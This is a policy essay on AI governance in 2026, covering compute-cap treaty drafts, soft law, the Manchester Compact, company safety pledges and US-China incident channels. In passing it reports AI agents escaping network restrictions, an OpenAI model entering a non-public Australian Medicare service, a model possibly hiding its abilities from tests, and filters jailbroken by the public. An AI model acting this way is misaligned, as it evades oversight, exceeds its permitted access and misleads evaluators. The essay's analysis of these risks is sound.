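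The limit was low even by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose to limit training compute, which can be measured, and left a wide safety margin. They describe the numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

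The treaty would also require owners to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. The ban therefore depends on finding the large clusters and checking what they do.

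Much of the AI industry could continue. Companies could keep running and selling existing models on monitored chips, and would still own those chips. They could train small models freely and build AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. The technical body could also allow training above the ceiling for purposes it judged safe.

The treaty would halt frontier development while barely affecting the deployment of current models. It would also give companies less reason to rush, because no developer could win customers by being first to train a more powerful general-purpose model. Companies would compete mainly on price and on products built around their existing models.

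This leniency towards existing models relies on an assumption that may be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Amodei's account of AI's progress in 2026 suggests that AI has reached this point or is close to it. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to be more intrusive than the draft.

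Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, but outline one possible six-stage path. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and efforts to track chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking compliance, and in the fourth the limits would take effect. The world would use the time gained to study safety and other problems, and eventually build superintelligence with precautions in place.

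The early stages are easier to agree to because they place little burden on developers, but frontier training could continue at full speed until the fourth stage. Meanwhile, chips would spread and models would improve, and Scher and colleagues expect both to make a treaty harder to enforce.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, impose extra restrictions, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

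If credible evidence showed that any state was working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, individual members could take what the draft calls "protective actions". They would normally try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. They would have to explain their purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop when the threat had ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

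The Council's consensus rule is a serious problem because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, leaving the other to act alone against a nuclear-armed rival. Protective actions could also target countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter, but a treaty can't remove the rights of a state outside it, and that state might regard an attack as the start of a war. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would accept limited force, and that stating the threat openly would deter violations. Such deterrence works only if governments believe both that superintelligence would be catastrophic and that their rivals would attack to prevent it.

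### Why a limit on compute is not a pause

Finke points out that AI models would keep improving even under a compute ceiling below the amount developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms would get better.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model that would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. The lower limit would weaken too, because in a little over four years developers could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with a run of less than 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would not monitor.

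Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would. Another such invention could undermine the limits with little warning.

For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover better methods of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and advances in AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research is also much harder to police than large data centres, since a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach. If this part of the treaty failed, governments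 would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold AI's abilities steady.

### How the treaty would end

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree on methods that work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Until then, a country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still take protective actions against it.

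Finke examined how comparable treaties end, including agreements on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None states the conditions under which its purpose is complete and the whole treaty lapses. They mainly cover how a dissatisfied country may leave. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need more than withdrawal terms, because many would want development to resume once it was safe.

Every simple rule for lifting the limits has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has passed, and companies could prepare to race when it arrives. A period without serious incidents might only show that the restrictions were working, and someone who wanted to keep the treaty could cause an incident deliberately. A test of safety research would measure more directly whether the danger has passed, but test results can be misleading. Finke describes an AI system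 that withstood 3,000 hours of attempts to make it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on these conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave early with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke wants to let members respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up.

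The two plans differ most when the United States and China disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits stay unless both countries agree to relax them. Under Finke's plan, extending the treaty requires agreement, so a government that expected to win a renewed race could refuse and let the treaty end. A treaty that expires would be easier to sign but would give less protection if safety research took longer than expected.

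### Narrower proposals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, which is less than a halt. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety organised the campaign and launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Over 90 organisations also signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

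The campaign endorses no particular list of bans, but its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Most of these would restrict how people use or release AI, not how developers train it. Another example, a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", comes closer to limiting the pace of development. Even this might not slow a developer whose managers had authorised AI to work on its own successor.

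The campaign found it easier to gather signatories than to win support from governments. It hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse the first red lines and that the Geneva Dialogue would define them, but neither did. Its remaining aim for 2026 was a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing states launching them, but by early December there was no sign of either.

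Senior UN officials have taken up parts of the idea. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that UN human rights chief Volker Türk asked the countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on common limits and independent verification. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The summit's own call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

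A treaty on autonomous weapons has more explicit government support than one limiting frontier AI. In September 2026, six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin that November (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 24 November, Guterres again urged states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such a treaty would constrain armies but not the training of general-purpose models.

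Other campaigners want national bans on superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued that governments should act before another warning incident. Bills in the United States and Britain would impose such bans (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British legislators asked the prime minister to support the British bill, proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). An American ban would matter more because it would cover most of the leading developers, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it would gain only about six months unless China stopped too.

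## The case for voluntary agreements first, and how developers have kept their pledges

A treaty that stopped frontier training would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither has offered it. Britain and others want to begin with promises instead. International lawyers call such promises soft law, which the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* defines as non-binding norms, principles and guidelines intended to influence behaviour. Supporters expect governments to agree on soft law sooner than on a treaty, and more governments to join. They also expect soft law to keep up with AI better than a treaty could, and eventually to become binding law.

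Voluntary agreements have a fairly good record on speed and membership. Sixteen companies made their safety pledge in Seoul six months after the Bletchley summit, whereas the Council of Europe's negotiators took about two years to produce a treaty text. China's government did not join the Seoul texts, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the companies' pledge alongside American, European, Korean and Emirati firms.

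Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give ease of revision as one reason states choose non-binding rules. This matters a good deal for AI because a test of biological knowledge that challenged the models of 2024 may be trivial for those of 2026. Experts can replace a voluntary test without asking dozens of parliaments to ratify the change. Non-binding rules also suit governments that can't yet tell how much a rule would burden them, since they can try it and stop if it turns out badly.

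Governments have used non-binding agreements for serious matters before. *Collective decision making in international governance* mentions the Copenhagen and Cancún climate accords and the Basel III rules for banks. Markets can penalise a bank that ignores Basel III, but nothing similar yet happens to an AI developer that ignores a pledge.

### How a promise becomes law

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, in *The Concept of Legalization*, divide the legal strength of an agreement into obligation (how far the parties are bound), precision (how exactly the rules define what they must do) and delegation (how much authority the parties give to others, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules). Each is a matter of degree. The Bletchley Declaration is low on all three, while a treaty with numerical limits and inspectors would be high. Governments can raise one at a time.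 They can also start with a few members and add more, or start with an easy subject and move to a harder one.

Suppose that forty governments and twenty companies make a non-binding promise to test, before release, whether models could help someone make biological weapons. The companies that keep the promise hire staff, write procedures and find out what testing costs, and governments learn which tests work. This removes some of the uncertainty that made everyone reluctant to sign anything binding. Companies that pay for testing also gain a reason to want it required of rivals that don't. A legislature that decides to act can then copy a text that much of the industry has already accepted.

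Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frontier safety policies voluntarily in 2023 and 2024, and the Seoul pledge spread the practice to other firms. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it. Anthropic, which already had one, endorsed the bill.

The California case also shows that only a small part of a voluntary commitment may become binding. The law requires developers to have a policy, but each company still decides what its policy requires. A developer can weaken its policy if it publishes the new version with an explanation, so the law does not protect any particular promise to stop.

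Early soft law can also determine the form of later binding rules. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, makes this connection for the soft-law work already under way. If the early texts concern disclosure, the eventual treaty may well be about disclosure too, which would be useful but far less restrictive than a limit on training.

Soft law also doesn't always lead to hard law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, say the two can work against each other as well as complement each other. A government that dislikes a proposed rule can promote a rival text and cite it whenever the rule comes up. The Carolina Principles, with their emphasis on national sovereignty, could be used this way. An older objection is that many international agreements only record what governments would have done anyway. Non-binding agreements are especially open to this objection, because governments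 sign most readily when they don't have to do anything new.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan for its 2027 G20 presidency is the most developed current attempt to start with soft law. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be at the centre of the presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he wanted members to agree on global principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare for AI's risks.

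Burnham went further on 30 November, before a committee of senior members of parliament. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
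- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The guardrail on human control could be by far the most demanding. The UN's Scientific Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, so a government that took the guardrail literally would have to hold back most advanced agents. But as a principle, it sets no level of reliability, so any developer could claim to comply. The guardrails on openness and independent checks are easier to turn into duties. None of the four guardrails mentions the speed of development, which is odd given the warning that came with them. If AI begins to improve itself, it will do so inside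 a company before any release, so the Compact's value depends heavily on whether its standards cover internal use.

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency later in December. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and the companies, and has asked the companies to be transparent. He spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his announcement, and planned to speak to Altman.

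POLITICO reported in early December that, under the plan, governments would begin with standards that firms could largely police themselves, and a formal deal would come later. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of the POLITICO report, Britain's first task is to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four principles. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

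The comparison makes the Compact look slightly more promising than it is, because Brown's counterparts had just watched their banks fail and wanted much the same thing. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American president rejects the global AI rules Burnham is seeking. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both the United States and China on board. The British government is also struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

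Self-policed standards may get past the American objection, since the G20 has already accepted voluntary cooperation, but the formal deal would face that objection directly. Britain could therefore secure the voluntary standards and stop there. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, which makes stopping there more harmful. For anyone worried about pace, this is probably the worst feature of the plan, because prolonged G20 talks on voluntary standards would also delay binding law in Britain.

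### What each tool would change about a release

A first stage would most likely include shared tests, technical standards and incident reporting. A developer might have finished training a model and hope to release it in three weeks, but suspect that it could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

If a developer writes its own tests, its managers can choose a favourable measure, or argue after a bad result that the test was too strict. A shared test with a threshold fixed in advance makes this harder. When the model crosses the threshold, the managers can add safeguards, wait, or release it and explain themselves to people who know what the result means. Waiting also puts them at less of a disadvantage if rivals have to take the same test. But without an agreed threshold, a shared test produces only a score. Even a good threshold would fail if the model recognised the test and hid what it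 could do. The company may also have used the model internally for months before anyone tested it.

A technical standard for safeguards could require that a model's filters withstand a set number of hours of attack by experts, or that the company protect the weights against a well-funded thief. A developer that fell short would have to spend days or months fixing the problem, which might delay the release. Customers could write the standard into their contracts, and a court could treat it as a measure of reasonable care, so it might have consequences even without a treaty.

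A standard's value depends on what it measures. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model, because the auditors examine procedures and not the model's abilities. Standards can also take a long time to write. The European bodies writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act missed their 2025 deadline, even though they had a law to work from and the European Commission was pressing them to finish. The claim that soft law is quick is truer of declarations than of standards detailed enough for engineers to apply.

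Incident reporting happens after something has gone wrong, so it has little effect on the release in question, but it can change later ones. If one developer reports that its agents escaped their network restrictions, a careful company will check its own agents for the same behaviour, and a government may ask whether the company checked.

*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026), calls for monitoring and reporting of incidents that arise after deployment. If "deployment" meant release to customers, a rule in those words would have missed the OpenAI incident of May to July, which took place while the company was training and testing its agents. A reporting duty that covered training and internal use would catch such cases, though it would still rely on companies to notice their own failures and admit to them.

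Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the work on safe and trustworthy AI at the Geneva Dialogue, want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing voluntary texts and the standards engineers already use. The texts include the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct for developers and the Seoul pledge. They call this a step with no downside, and it would spare small countries from inventing their own rules. They also say developers should release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds. The baseline wouldn't meet this much stronger demand, because no existing text contains the agreed thresholds.

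### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the closest thing yet to a voluntary international agreement on pacing. Sixteen companies originally signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, and four more joined later.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

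The pledge covers training as well as release, which almost no government text does, and it names stopping as a possible outcome. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them and decides which safeguards are enough. By Abbott and colleagues' criteria, the pledge would score low on obligation and delegation. It would score unevenly on precision, because it set an exact deadline for publication but let each company define its own duty to stop.

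Companies best kept the most specific part of their pledge, which was to publish frameworks by the Paris deadline. Twelve eventually published one, ten of them original signatories. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Other companies published nothing comparable. This is a respectable result for a voluntary deadline with no penalty for lateness, and some of the firms would probably not have written a framework without the deadline.

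### Scores for published policies

Several groups have graded the companies' efforts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assessed the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified a capability level at which the company would pause development.

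That last gap matters most for pacing, because developers promised a stopping point at Seoul, but the documents written to carry out the pledge mostly left that point undefined.

SaferAI, the French non-profit behind that work, had rated five leading developers in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, published a broader index in December 2025. It asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies on around three dozen indicators, including safety research, information sharing, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling very advanced AI.

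| Developer | SaferAI: quality of risk management | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D range |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D range |

Both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but give even them low marks. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, which suggests that the middle rankings depend on what the graders chose to count. No company in the institute's index got more than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI. The institute has a strong view of what companies should do, so its grades reflect how closely companies match that view as well as how well they keep their own promises.

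Starting in 2023, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

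A zero there means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. It doesn't prove that the weights were unprotected, since companies have sensible reasons not to describe their security in detail. All three studies have this problem because they rely mainly on what companies publish. A company that published a good policy but routinely ignored it would score well, while one that quietly postponed a model for safety reasons would get no credit. The scores are therefore decent evidence about openness and planning but weak evidence about whether any company slowed down.

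They are also from 2025, and the company with the highest marks for its policy has since rewritten it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the template for many other developers' policies. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of required safeguards. If a model was about to reach a level for which the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model until they were. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for its competitors to do the same. From October 2024, however, a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

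In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that drops this promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several of the strictest safeguards to the industry list. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals, and to get outside reviews of some of those reports. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

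Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones set the pace and the developer that stopped can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements without government help.

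The reasons have some merit. A threshold that nobody can measure is a poor trigger for an expensive decision, and the old policy was based on the assumption that other companies and governments would follow with rules of their own, which mostly didn't happen. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

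A harsher criticism is that the old promise mattered only in the situation Anthropic now gives as its reason for dropping it, since a developer that loses nothing by pausing doesn't need a commitment to pause. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead and how large the risk is. The condition also fits poorly with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and which makes no exception for what rivals are doing.

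OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025. Its revised safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. So two of the leading signatories now make their restraint depend partly on how their competitors behave.

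Anthropic's decision both weakens and supports the case for soft law. Supporters value voluntary rules because they are easy to revise, but this also let Anthropic remove the most important sentence in its policy without anyone's permission. Yet Anthropic's reason was that it would have been stopping alone, and an international pledge is supposed to remove that reason. Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down together is consistent with the February decision. A compact would answer Anthropic's stated objection if all the leading developers accepted the same stopping point, instead of each writing its own as they did under the Seoul pledge.

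### Releases that companies delayed or changed

Companies have sometimes altered a release for safety reasons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Under its policy at the time, it released the model with stronger filters and tighter security for the weights. There is no public evidence that the policy delayed the release.

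OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. This is one of the clearer cases of a delay for safety, but it lasted only a few weeks, until early August. The model was also less capable than the best one OpenAI was already selling, so waiting did not put the company's lead at risk.

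Commercial pressure has worked against the pledges. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The launch came days before the Seoul summit. The *Financial Times* reported a year later that outside testers who once had months with a new OpenAI model now had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, which is possible, since computers can run many of the tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety report until weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, which the company denied, and the model stayed on sale throughout.

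These few public cases come from only three companies, and a developer that abandoned a dangerous training run might never mention it. But on this evidence, voluntary pledges have led companies to write policies and strengthen safeguards, and sometimes to wait a few weeks. No company in these cases halted the training of its most advanced model.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. A developer could record its planned release date, its test results and what it changed as a result, and show this record to an evaluator such as the AI Security Institute. Only a company whose tests never changed anything would be embarrassed by the record. The Compact's guardrails on openness and independent checks are broad enough to include it.

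## Whether an agreement needs every country or only a few

Britain is taking the Manchester Compact to the G20, which includes the United States and China but leaves out most countries. Some people think the G20 is larger than necessary, because only the countries that host frontier AI developers can slow frontier AI. For them, a deal between the United States and China, perhaps with a few others, would be enough. Others think the G20 is too small. They argue that a deal among a few powers would lack legitimacy elsewhere, could leave most countries without the benefits of AI, and might push development into countries that hadn't joined.

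### The case for a small deal

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If these two agreed on a limit, it would cover nearly all frontier training even if every other country ignored it. A promise by the other 191 UN members to stop training frontier models would change almost nothing if the United States and China carried on.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a joint American and Chinese pause would last about four times as long as an American pause alone before another developer caught up, so other countries' absence would start to matter only later. These are guesses from 2025, and AI that helps with research has probably shortened both periods.

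Two governments can also discuss things they would never tell 191 others, such as what a model can do in a cyberattack. They can trade concessions across subjects, and no third country can remove text from their agreement. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel within a week of the American proposal. The UN took nearly two years to hold the first meeting of its dialogue on AI after deciding to have one, though it was building an institution for the whole world, while the United States and China had agreed on little more than a sentence.

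A deal between only two governments is vulnerable because it depends on their relationship. A crisis over Taiwan or tariffs could end it suddenly. The two might also agree on terms that mainly protect their lead over everyone else.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed until Donald Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to renew them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

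On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he described a communication channel, far short of a treaty. Greer said that the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, although China has consistently wanted to reopen discussion of them.

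China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion in New York, held during regular US-China trade consultations, the two countries' first dialogue on the subject, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only in this series, because the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi spoke beside him of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) saw a gap between the Trump administration's public stance and its private diplomacy.

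The US and Chinese governments separately announced that they had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would create a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, while China kept "AI". SI is now Trump's preferred term for AI, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over machines that surpass humans at everything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

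Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to set up the direct channel and to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), there was no commitment to slow AI development.

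Six days later, the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

### The November exchange

Both governments had promised another exchange in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, during an hour-long meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, but it does not mention a separate session of the dialogue between officials. It remains unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange or whether officials also met.

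Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could hold AI back.

Bessent described a more definite result on 20 November, when he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no military agreement, only Xi's general point about human control. Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The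 agreement may help prevent war, but it does not affect when a company trains or releases a model.

### What remains undefined about the channel

The United States and China have not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel with the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

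For example, an American developer's AI agent might escape during training and break into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The company's engineers would see an intrusion coming from American computers. A quick message from the American government could stop the Chinese government from retaliating. But the developer would first have to notice the escape and tell the American government, which would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report and admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. The Chinese government would also have to believe the message, knowing that a real attacker might call an attack an accident.

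Although the channel is far from an agreement to slow down AI, it is useful groundwork and could affect the pace of AI indirectly. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company hasn't disclosed, so a government that takes the channel seriously has a reason to make its own developers report failures, including those in training. Alerts would also give each side a record of what the other had found worrying. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even that.

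An alert system between Washington and Beijing would also leave out other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Information Age*. The alert system would not have helped Australia, which is a close American ally.

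### The case for including everyone

The Australian incident illustrates one of the best arguments for a universal process. People in every country bear some of the risk from frontier AI, but only two governments have much say over it. If those two agreed on an acceptable level of risk, they would be setting it for everyone. At the Geneva Dialogue, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too consequential "to be shaped by a few" (Zhang, 2026, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*).

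Legitimacy has practical effects too. A government that helped write a rule has more reason to enforce it and less reason to see it as a way of keeping poorer countries down. A universal process also includes countries that play little part in AI now but may later host large data centres. Reaching an agreement with these countries is easier before they have an industry to protect.

The Geneva Dialogue widened participation. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for the research group Digital Futures Lab, Aneja and Gupta (2026) report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The group welcomed the Dialogue's openness but doubted that talk alone would lead to action. Aneja and Gupta also regard the absence of the United States as a serious political signal.

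The biggest problem for this position is that the country that matters most for frontier AI largely stayed away, so the process was open to all countries but not universal in practice. The UN could give legitimacy to a limit that the host countries had already accepted, but it has no obvious way to make them accept one.

### Why many governments put access first

Most developing countries have almost none of the computing power used for frontier AI, so their governments have no frontier training to restrain. These countries lack affordable computing power, trained engineers, reliable electricity and models that work well in local languages. Their people could gain from better diagnosis in clinics without doctors or better advice for farmers, and these benefits are easier to picture than a Californian laboratory losing control of an AI system.

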